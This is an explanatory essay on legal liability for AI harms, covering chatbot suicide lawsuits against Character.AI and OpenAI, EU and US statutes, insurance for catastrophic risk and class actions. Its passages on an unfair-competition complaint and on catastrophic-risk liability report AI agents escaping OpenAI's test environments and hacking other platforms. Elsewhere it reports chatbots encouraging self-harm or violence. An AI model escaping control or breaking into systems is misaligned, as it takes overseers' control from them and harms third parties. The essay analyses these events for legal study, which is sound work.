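Garcia sued on 22 October 2024, represented by the Social Media Victims Law Center (2024) and the Tech Justice Law Project. The defendants were Character Technologies, which made the app; its two founders; and Google, where both founders had worked on a similar chatbot that Google declined to release. The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the suit. In deciding such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether the law would then give her a claim. In an order on 21 May 2025, Conway let most of the suit proceed (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025).

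The defendants argued that Character.AI is a service, and that strict liability applies only to products. A good deal of precedent supported them. Courts have refused to treat the ideas in a video game or in *Dungeons & Dragons* books as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeal court held that a publisher was not strictly liable for the contents of a mushroom encyclopaedia, even though two people had nearly died after relying on it. But the same court said that aeronautical charts are products, since pilots use them more like a compass than a book, and suggested that software might be a product too.

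Conway divided Garcia's complaint along similar lines, treating the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design but not where it concerned the ideas expressed in it. On design, Garcia objected that the app did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or block indecent material, and made characters imitate human habits such as stuttering.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows internet cases, calls this distinction "completely nonsensical". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are a form of expression. His objection is strongest against the complaint about human mannerisms, since a character's stutter is part of the text. It is weaker against the missing age check, which a court can assess without reading any conversation. Goldman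 also thought the First Amendment, which protects free speech, ruled out compulsory age checks online. A month after Conway's ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites.

Google said it was only an investor and a supplier of computing services. Conway allowed the claim that Google had made a component of the app, because Garcia alleged that the underlying model was invented at Google and that Google had helped integrate it. She also let Garcia argue that Google knowingly assisted in distributing a defective product, since its staff had studied the dangers of its models. Goldman worries that any company that supplies a model could become liable for whatever others build with it.

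### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment blocked the whole suit, saying its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote. It compared the characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court held in 2011 are protected speech. "The medium makes no difference", the company wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News.

Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights in its defence, just as a beer seller was once allowed to challenge a law that stopped young men from buying beer. But she wanted to know how a chatbot's output resembles a film or a game in the ways that matter. Speech expresses something, and she doubted that a person chooses what to express when a company leaves that choice to a language model. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised the same doubt in a 2024 case about social media. Conway wrote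 that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". This left the question open, although some reports said she had ruled that the output was not speech.

Goldman replies that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only real question is whose speech they are. He thinks the company weakened its case by relying on its users' rights instead of its own right to publish. The free-speech group FIRE asked for an early appeal, warning in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that first rulings on a new technology sometimes shape the law for decades.

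Goldman is probably right that the output is speech, but a company can still be liable for some speech. Massachusetts convicted Michelle Carter of manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend, by text and telephone, to kill himself, and in 2019 the state's highest court rejected her free-speech defence. The companies can cite *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which a California appeal court threw out a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. But Osbourne recorded his song for the public, whereas a chatbot responds to what one person has just told it. That makes the chatbot's messages more like Carter's, although nobody at Character Technologies wrote them or knew that Sewell was in danger.

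### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It has defeated many suits against social networks over their users' posts. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. *Garcia* does not establish that, because the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the argument that the app was a service rather than a product.

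The text of the law seems to favour the families. A company loses protection for content it helped to create, even in part, and a chatbot composes its own replies. A developer could answer that the model only recombines what other people wrote, or that users wrote the descriptions behind many of Character.AI's characters. It would still have to explain why the chatbot's replies count as someone else's content.

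Even social networks, which do carry other people's posts, have struggled with this defence when plaintiffs attack the design of the service. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge again rejected it and sent three cases by young users to trial. Stan notes that verdicts against social media companies had reached $375 million by June 2026.

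### The settlement

On 7 January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found that the filings neither admitted liability nor disclosed terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Character Technologies had barred under-18s from open-ended chats the previous autumn.

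The settlement presumably brought the families money sooner than a trial would have. It also meant that no appeal court considered whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is speech. Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, though lawyers for other families can cite it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. Their claim resembles the hypothetical example of the missing cut-off.

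In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and people he trusted more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people around him (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). The company denied that ChatGPT caused his death and blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes this passage and adds that OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

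Causation is a serious defence because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the link to whatever someone else did earlier. The usual exceptions involve custody, as in a hospital or a prison. In *Garcia*, the defendants said they had no such control over Sewell. Conway agreed that nothing supported a duty based on custody, but held that a company that releases a product with a foreseeable danger has a duty to reduce that danger. She did not have to decide whether the app had caused his death. At trial, a family has to prove causation, often against evidence of earlier depression or of other people who missed the signs.

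Misuse is a weaker defence because makers are generally expected to guard against foreseeable misuse, and people in distress predictably confide in chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users discussed suicide with ChatGPT each week. If a jury finds that a user was partly at fault, California law normally reduces the damages in proportion. The 100 referrals are better evidence for the company, since they show that a safeguard existed and worked as intended. The family can answer that a reasonable design would have tried something else after the first few referrals failed.

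National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says ChatGPT is a service, and notes that it may be hard to specify an alternative design for a model's output. But a plaintiff can propose a cut-off, an age check or a version of the model that flatters users less. In strict liability cases, California lets plaintiffs use a company's later improvements as evidence that a safer design was possible, which federal courts generally do not allow. OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT since Adam's death may therefore help the families.

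### Proceeding No. 5431

In November 2025 seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes the suit by the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose suicide they attribute to GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT. The plaintiffs asked the courts to place their cases and the Raines' before one judge. They argued that the suits challenged the same features of the same product, including its memory for intimate details, its humanlike manner and its tendency to agree with users.

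OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her after confiding his delusions to ChatGPT. On 3 February 2026 a judge granted the request for twelve cases, which became Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) also paused all twelve until a judge took charge of them, so the Raines, who had sued first, had to wait for the others.

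In a coordinated proceeding, unlike a class action, each family keeps its own suit and its own claim for damages. The families share the cost of experts and of searching the company's records. They also get one ruling on issues such as whether ChatGPT is a product, so a loss on such an issue applies to all of them. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. By then Microsoft was also a defendant, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

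In October the campaign group that helped bring the Garcia case filed more suits. Tech Justice Law (2026) says one concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness who died after ChatGPT drew him into discussions about suffering and death. Two others are by adults who say ChatGPT made them psychotic. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits as of 1 December. *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, a November report by the local broadcaster KQED, says the families are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

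Other cases are outside the proceeding. The estate of Suzanne Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, is suing OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because of the one in state court. In April he refused and accused the company of "repeatedly" misstating the law, Courthouse News reported. In Florida, a woman has sued over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In North Carolina, parents are suing Google because their 13-year-old daughter spent months discussing suicide with its AI tools on a school laptop (Love (2026), *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*).

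Suzanne Adams was a bystander, and the rule protecting bystanders could matter a great deal to people who have never used a chatbot. Their cases are harder to prove, because a jury has to trace the harm back through another person's crime to the chatbot.

### Does liability make products safer?

George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed managers at large manufacturers for *Designing Safer Products* (1983) and found that the threat of liability influenced design more than regulation did. But companies mostly learned from the verdicts that they should be careful, and seldom learned what to change in their designs.

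Companies sometimes say that liability also stops them from developing new products. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore tested this claim in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), comparing liability costs with research spending across American manufacturers. At the average level of liability costs, companies spent about 15 per cent more on research, relative to their size, than they would have without those costs. Research spending fell only where liability costs were very high. The study compares industries that differ in many other ways, so it cannot firmly establish that liability costs caused these changes.

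*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, studies something closer to an experiment. Around 1990 a small company called Vitek went bankrupt after its jaw implants failed. Patients sued DuPont instead, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent millions of dollars on them. It and other big suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that implant patents then fell by roughly a third relative to patents on other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting of new materials did not change noticeably. In 1998 Congress passed a law to protect suppliers of such materials.

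This supports Goldman's concern about Google's liability for Character.AI. If a company that licenses a general model can be sued over every app built on it, it may stop licensing to small developers. But implants were a tiny market for DuPont, which lost little by leaving. Licensing models is a main business for several AI developers, so they have more reason to keep licensing and insist on safeguards. Patents are also an imperfect measure, since some of the missing implants might have been as bad as Vitek's.

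In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell doubt that product liability is worth its cost for widely sold products. They argue that manufacturers already have reasons to make these products safe, because regulators watch them and bad publicity reduces sales, and that many victims have insurance. They estimate that each dollar that reaches a victim costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. In research on small aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines, they found no good evidence that more litigation had reduced accidents. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that this evidence was too thin to support such a conclusion, and that injured people are owed redress from those who wronged them, whether or not lawsuits reduce accidents.

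A later study of small planes also supports the sceptics. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers once a plane was more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that the chance of an accident in planes past that age then fell by about 14 per cent. Owners who could no longer sue flew less at night and took more precautions. Losing the right to sue is unlikely to make a 14-year-old more careful if the child doesn't know that a chatbot is dangerous.

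Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker for chatbots than for cars, even though chatbots are widely sold. The United States has no safety regulator for chatbots comparable to the one for cars. And much of the bad publicity that is supposed to discipline developers has come from the lawsuits. For example, the press learned what Character.AI's characters had said to Sewell Setzer largely because his mother sued.

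John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST, argues that strict liability would discourage AI systems that do more good than harm, because courts see the injuries and miss the benefits. That is a good argument against making developers pay for every injury, but the risk-utility test already lets a developer show a jury what users would lose under a safer design.

### Harms that product liability does not reach

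Product liability covers injury to a person or their property. Derek Mobley, the job applicant suing Workday, has suffered neither in the sense the law requires, and the employers who bought Workday's software may have been satisfied with it. A rejected applicant has to use employment discrimination law instead.

People also usually cannot recover a purely financial loss through product liability. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), defective turbines had damaged only themselves, and the Supreme Court held that the ships' operators could recover only what their contracts allowed. Someone who pays a tax penalty after following a chatbot's advice is in much the same position, and the contract is likely to be the developer's terms of use. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have cited poor tax advice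 in their complaints against the company. They can do so because they are suing under consumer protection laws, mainly over misleading claims about safety.

Claimants normally also have to show that the product harmed a particular person. Suppose an illness kills 100 patients a year, and a flawed medical chatbot raises the number to 110. The chatbot has killed ten people, but the chance that it killed any particular patient who died is only 10 in 110, or about 9 per cent. A family has to show that the product more likely than not caused the death, so on these figures alone all 110 families would lose, even if everyone agreed that the chatbot was defective.

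Some dangerous conduct has not yet injured anyone who could sue. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four non-profit groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, concerns AI agents that acted without human control. It alleges that hundreds of them escaped from OpenAI's test environments in July and hacked another company's platform. The groups seek an injunction under California's unfair competition law and do not claim that a defective product injured them, but they still have to show that they themselves lost money or property.

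## Statutes that make AI harm easier to sue over

Judges developed most of the product liability law behind the chatbot cases by deciding individual disputes. A legislature can change the rules before a dispute arises. It can let more people sue and reduce what they have to prove, for instance by dropping the need to show carelessness or a financial loss. It can also make the company hand over its records, and set the damages for a breach so that a case over a small loss is worth a lawyer's time.

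The European Union has focused mainly on proof and evidence, while American states have mainly addressed who may sue and for how much. Several states allow only officials to enforce their laws.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

A 1985 European directive established strict liability for defective products, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. Directive 2024/2853 settles the question by defining software as a product, and a company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A company that sells somebody else's AI agent under its own brand also counts as the manufacturer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Free open-source software supplied outside any business is exempt.

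The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected after publication (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*). An older chatbot stays under the old rules until its developer substantially modifies it, which will happen soon for most chatbots. Manufacturers can no longer escape liability for software they still control by showing that the defect arose after the sale, so a faulty update or a missing security update can make them liable (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

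The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. American plaintiffs can routinely demand the company's records, but in much of Europe each side relies largely on its own documents. Under the new directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.

The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to comply with a disclosure order, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.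 The company can rebut all of these presumptions. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes both the disclosure rule and the presumptions as novel.

A French family in the Raines' position could therefore ask for the developer's safety tests, and the developer would damage its own case by withholding them. The presumption about safety rules will help claimants less for now, because the EU has delayed a core part of the AI Act, its main law on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A developer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may abolish this defence, but where they keep it, it could help a developer whose model behaves in a way that no researcher had seen before.

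The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and the loss of personal data. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss do not qualify by themselves. A customer whose AI agent wastes her savings has no claim under it, and neither does a job applicant rejected by biased software.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only about a third of them had published a draft. Austria's consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, and Januschewsky writes that the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. People in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot sue a company under the directive. They have to use the old national law, which judges must interpret as far as possible in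 line with the new rules, or try to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

### Why the EU withdrew the AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive for harms outside product liability. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but once they showed that a company broke a duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Because the proposal relied on each country's ordinary fault law, it could have helped victims of discrimination as well as people with physical injuries.

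The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. Stanciuc also attributes the decision to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In October 2026 the parties that support the Commission's president argued about the withdrawal in the European Parliament. Socialists called it a big mistake. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That may be a good reason not to add new duties, but officials enforce the Act, and it gives injured people a right to complain but no right to compensation.

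Some of the new interest in liability law comes from accidents during testing, which Jahangir (2026) discussed with a European policy researcher and a member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Product liability starts when a company puts a product on the market. If a model escapes from a test environment and damages someone's files, its developer can argue that it had not yet released a product. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the Parliament, wants a new liability law that covers testing and development.

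### Illinois's biometric privacy law

In 2007 Pay By Touch, which let shoppers in Illinois pay by fingerprint, went bankrupt, and customers did not know who would end up with their prints. The next year Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act. Before collecting a person's fingerprint or face scan, a company must tell them in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get their written consent. "Any person aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was careless, or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted deliberately, plus legal fees.

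The Illinois Supreme Court decided what "aggrieved" means in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019). A 14-year-old boy on a school trip had given an amusement park his thumbprint to get a season pass, and nobody had told him or his mother in writing what the park would do with it. The park argued that the family could not sue because the print had never leaked or been misused. The court held unanimously that the violation was enough to sue. It reasoned that people cannot replace a fingerprint, so making them wait for proof of misuse would defeat the law's purpose.

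Fixed damages under the same law can become excessive. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had its workers scan a finger to see their pay slips. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the court ruled 4–3 that every scan was a separate violation. The company estimated that it might owe up to 9,500 workers more than $17 billion, or about $1.8 million each. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery. At $5,000 each, those workers could then claim at most $47.5 million.

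### California's chatbot laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol against content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone who "suffers injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025).

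The law firm ZwillGen concludes that claimants under SB 243 do not have to prove a financial loss. That makes the law easier to use than California's unfair competition law. It is still narrower than the Illinois act because it requires an "injury in fact", a phrase from the federal standing test. A teenager who was not given a required reminder but came to no harm would probably lose.

SB 243 also sets no standard for how well a protocol must work. A company whose chatbot kept referring a suicidal user to crisis services, as OpenAI says ChatGPT did with Adam Raine, could argue that it had complied. California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Operators must work out every user's age or give everybody the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the operator must alert the parents. OpenAI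 supported the bill (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

A child or parent can sue under the new law, but only over certain failures, including those involving crisis referrals and notice to parents, according to a press release from the California State Senate. Independent auditors check compliance with the law's other requirements and report to the attorney general.

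AB 316, also in force since January 2026, applies to every kind of AI. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A Canadian tribunal member rejected a similar argument in 2024, in a case about Air Canada's chatbot, which had given a bereaved customer wrong information about fares in 2022. The member described the airline as suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

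AB 316 probably changes less than it seems to. It stops developers from arguing that the model caused the harm autonomously. The text, on Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, still lets them argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it because nobody could have predicted what the model would do, or that somebody else shares the blame.

### Connecticut, and laws that only officials can enforce

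From October 2027, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) will require employers to give applicants written notice before software helps decide whether to hire them. The notice must include the tool's trade name and the kinds and sources of personal data it uses. This would help the applicant with the form emails, who has never heard of Workday. But if the employer sends no notice, only the state's attorney general can act, and she may not learn that there was anything to report. If she gets a notice and suspects bias, she can bring an ordinary discrimination complaint, and the employer cannot use its reliance on the software as a defense.

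Lawyers disagree about whether families can sue under the act's rules on companion chatbots for minors. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thinks they can, while the Future of Privacy Forum thinks they cannot (*SB 5 in Five*). Most parts of the act that the attorney general enforces state that they create no private right of action. The part on minors lacks that statement but still reserves enforcement "solely" to the attorney general. The word "solely" favours the Forum's reading, and a court will probably have to settle the question after the rules take effect in January 2027.

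Colorado also rewrote its AI law in 2026. Only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem (*AI Regulatory Roundup*, 2026). That is reasonable for a missing notice, but it does little for someone who has already lost a job.

New York City's audit law for hiring tools shows what can go wrong when people depend on officials to enforce a law. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, state auditors reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement had been "ineffective", with misdirected complaints and superficial reviews. The city found one breach among the 32 companies it checked, but the auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies.

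Texas has had a biometric law similar to Illinois's since 2009, but only the state attorney general can enforce it, and the first suit came in 2022. Two years later the state won $1.4 billion from Meta, none of which went to the people whose faces Facebook had scanned. By then, Facebook users in Illinois had shared in a $650 million settlement with the company.

Opponents of private rights of action can point to the suit against White Castle, a hamburger chain, over its pay-slip scanner. An official can decide that such a case is a low priority, but a lawyer paid a percentage of the award looks for many identical violations and a defendant able to pay. Many of the Illinois suits have been against employers that use fingerprint time clocks, not companies that built face recognition. Fixed damages can also push a company to settle a weak case, because losing would ruin it.

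Those are reasons to limit damages and the breaches people can sue over, as Illinois did in 2024 and California did in Adam's Law, but they are weaker reasons to abolish the right to sue, given how little New York's officials found.

### Federal preemption

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption, and this could undo much of the progress described here. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, while leaving the states in charge of matters such as child protection and consumer fraud. Ropes & Gray's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law Covering Employment, Healthcare and Online Safety* (2026) reported in June that Congress had so far declined. Under that plan, California's rules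 for children would be less likely to be overridden than Connecticut's rules on hiring.

The same month, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). As of early December, no federal statute had displaced state AI laws in general. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, possibly alongside a federal standard.

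Federal law can block ordinary injury claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by a patient whose catheter had burst inside his artery, because federal regulators had approved the device and Congress had barred states from adding their own safety requirements. The Court reasoned that a jury verdict under state law would be such a requirement. A federal AI law with similar wording could end cases like the Raines'. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would instead create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems.

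### Strict liability and compulsory insurance for catastrophes

A lawsuit works as a deterrent only if the company can pay. If a developer worth $100 billion releases a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million, or one per cent of the expected harm.

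In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes treating the training and release of the most advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then pay for the harm no matter how careful they had been. When a model caused a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. In Weil's example, the developer leaves $9.9 billion of expected harm out of its calculations. If a smaller accident of the same kind had a 50% chance of happening, the court would have to add about $20 billion to the damages.

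Steven Shavell, a sceptic about product liability for widely sold goods, gave the main economic argument for strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In a negligence case, a court considers how carefully a driver drove, but seldom whether the trip was worth making. A driver who must pay for every accident has to consider both. Similarly, a strictly liable developer would have to consider whether to train a dangerous model at all.

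To award the punitive damages Weil proposes, a court would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ enormously. The Supreme Court also indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. An accident that did $50 million of damage would then support punitive damages of perhaps $450 million, far below $20 billion.

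Compulsory insurance avoids the need for huge verdicts. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, up to a limit, and requiring them to insure against that liability. The proposal is modeled on nuclear power. American reactor operators must carry about $500 million of insurance per site. If an accident costs more, all operators must contribute to a shared fund, which brings total coverage to about $16 billion, and their liability stops there. Each operator therefore has a reason to care how its competitors run their reactors.

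In 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, but the Commission left both out of its 2022 proposal. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Altman suggested it after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

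Insurers have decades of records on nuclear reactors but nothing comparable for AI catastrophes. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), that insurers do much to make their customers safer, since insurers can often raise the price or limit the cover instead. A small developer that publishes its model's weights might find no insurer at any price, in which case a duty to insure would amount to a ban. The government could sell the cover, but taxpayers would then carry the risk that the law was supposed to put on developers.

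## Class actions in the United States

AI systems can cause losses too small to attract a lawyer. If a tenant-screening program wrongly rejects a woman's application for an apartment, she may lose $300 in application fees and extra rent. American lawyers often work for a share of what they win, but a quarter of $300 is only $75. A class action combines her claim with those of everyone else the program wrongly rejected.

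A lawyer working on those terms will take the case only if, roughly,

*p* × *N* × *d* × *f* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of winning, *N* the number of people in the class, *d* the damages each is owed, *f* the lawyer's share and *C* the cost of the case. With a 40 per cent chance of winning, damages of $300 and a 25 per cent share, the lawyer can expect $30 per member. A case that costs $3 million then needs 100,000 members to break even. That number is sensitive to the details:

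| What changes | Members needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 |
| Each member lost only $50 | 600,000 |
| A law fixes damages at $1,000 each | 30,000 |
| Testing the software adds $3 million to the cost | 200,000 |
| Only 23 per cent of members can claim damages | about 435,000 |

The last row uses the share of the class that could claim damages in *TransUnion*.

Lawsuits over AI tend to be expensive because the plaintiffs have to pay statisticians to test the software or a large sample of its decisions, and often have to fight for access first. They are also slow, and a law firm working for a share of the damages earns nothing while a case is pending. Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, and the judge will not hear arguments about certifying a class until March 2027.

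### Certification

Until a judge certifies the class, the plaintiff represents only herself and *N* is one. Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets four conditions for every class:

- The members are too numerous to join the suit one by one.
- They share a question whose answer would help to resolve all their claims.
- The named plaintiffs' claims are typical of the others.
- The named plaintiffs and their lawyers will represent everyone adequately.

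The third condition prevented Mobley from representing women in a sex discrimination claim. In November 2025 he asked to add three named plaintiffs and sex discrimination claims, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

Betty Dukes's class action against Walmart failed on the second condition. She sued on behalf of about 1.5 million women, alleging that the company paid them less than men and promoted them less often. Walmart had left those decisions to local managers at some 3,400 stores. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that nothing connected the managers' decisions, so the reason one manager passed over one woman would not explain why another woman was passed over.

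A class that wants damages must also show that the common questions "predominate" over the individual ones, and that a class action is the best way to resolve the dispute. To decide the first point, the judge has to predict what evidence the trial would involve. In the tenant-screening case, the evidence that the program is biased would be the same for everyone, but whether a particular tenant would otherwise have got the flat depends on her income, her references and who else applied. If evidence about individual tenants would take up most of the trial, the judge will probably refuse to certify the class. The judge could instead certify a class on the question of bias alone and leave the rest to individual suits, but few people would sue on their own over $300.

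Members of a damages class must receive notice and can leave the class. Those who stay are bound by the result, even if the class loses.

The rules are easier for a class that wants an injunction. The plaintiffs must show that the defendant treated the whole class alike, so that a single order would help everyone. They do not have to show predominance, and members have no right to leave. In *Dukes* all nine justices agreed that the women could not use this route to get individual back pay.

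An injunction class is a good fit for people who mainly want a developer to fix its software. But it produces no damages from which to pay the lawyers, so they need either a law that makes a losing defendant pay their fees, as American civil rights laws do, or a non-profit that can fund the case. Many plaintiffs ask for both an injunction and damages.

### When one program decides for everyone

Dukes might have won certification if Walmart had used one program to choose whom to promote. A statistician could have tested it for bias, and the result would have applied to every woman it scored. In her case, the Supreme Court accepted that a biased test given to all applicants would raise a common question.

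Tenants have made a similar argument about RealPage, whose software suggests rents to landlords who would otherwise compete with one another. They say the software replaced many separate decisions with one system. The defendants answer that it only makes recommendations and that each landlord sets its own rents. A case looks more like *Dukes* the freer people are to ignore the program they use.

AI can also make people's experiences less alike. A bank that used to give every customer the same leaflet may now have a chatbot advise each one separately. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two customers who ask the same question may get different answers. If the customers say the bank misled them, a court might have to read every conversation.

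Legislators can make it easier for chatbot users to sue as a class by making developers liable for how they train or design their models. Each user gets different answers, but the developer trained the underlying model only once, so such a law gives users a common claim.

A law can also ban a tool regardless of its results. Brendan Baker applied for a job at CVS, a pharmacy chain, which had him record a video interview for software to assess. He alleged that this amounted to a lie-detector test, which employers in Massachusetts may not require. If he was right, every applicant who took the test had the same claim, whatever their score. Illinois's biometric law has a similar effect. But after *TransUnion*, people whom the software did not harm may be unable to collect damages in federal court.

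### Harms that only a group can prove

Suppose a lender's program rejects 5,000 Black applicants, and tests show that an unbiased program would have rejected 4,000. The bias caused 1,000 rejections, but nobody can say which ones. Running the applications through a fairer program would not identify them, because several programs can be equally fair overall and still make different decisions about the same applicant. Each applicant can show only a one-in-five chance that bias cost her the loan. If she sues alone, she will probably lose, like the families in the example of the flawed medical chatbot.

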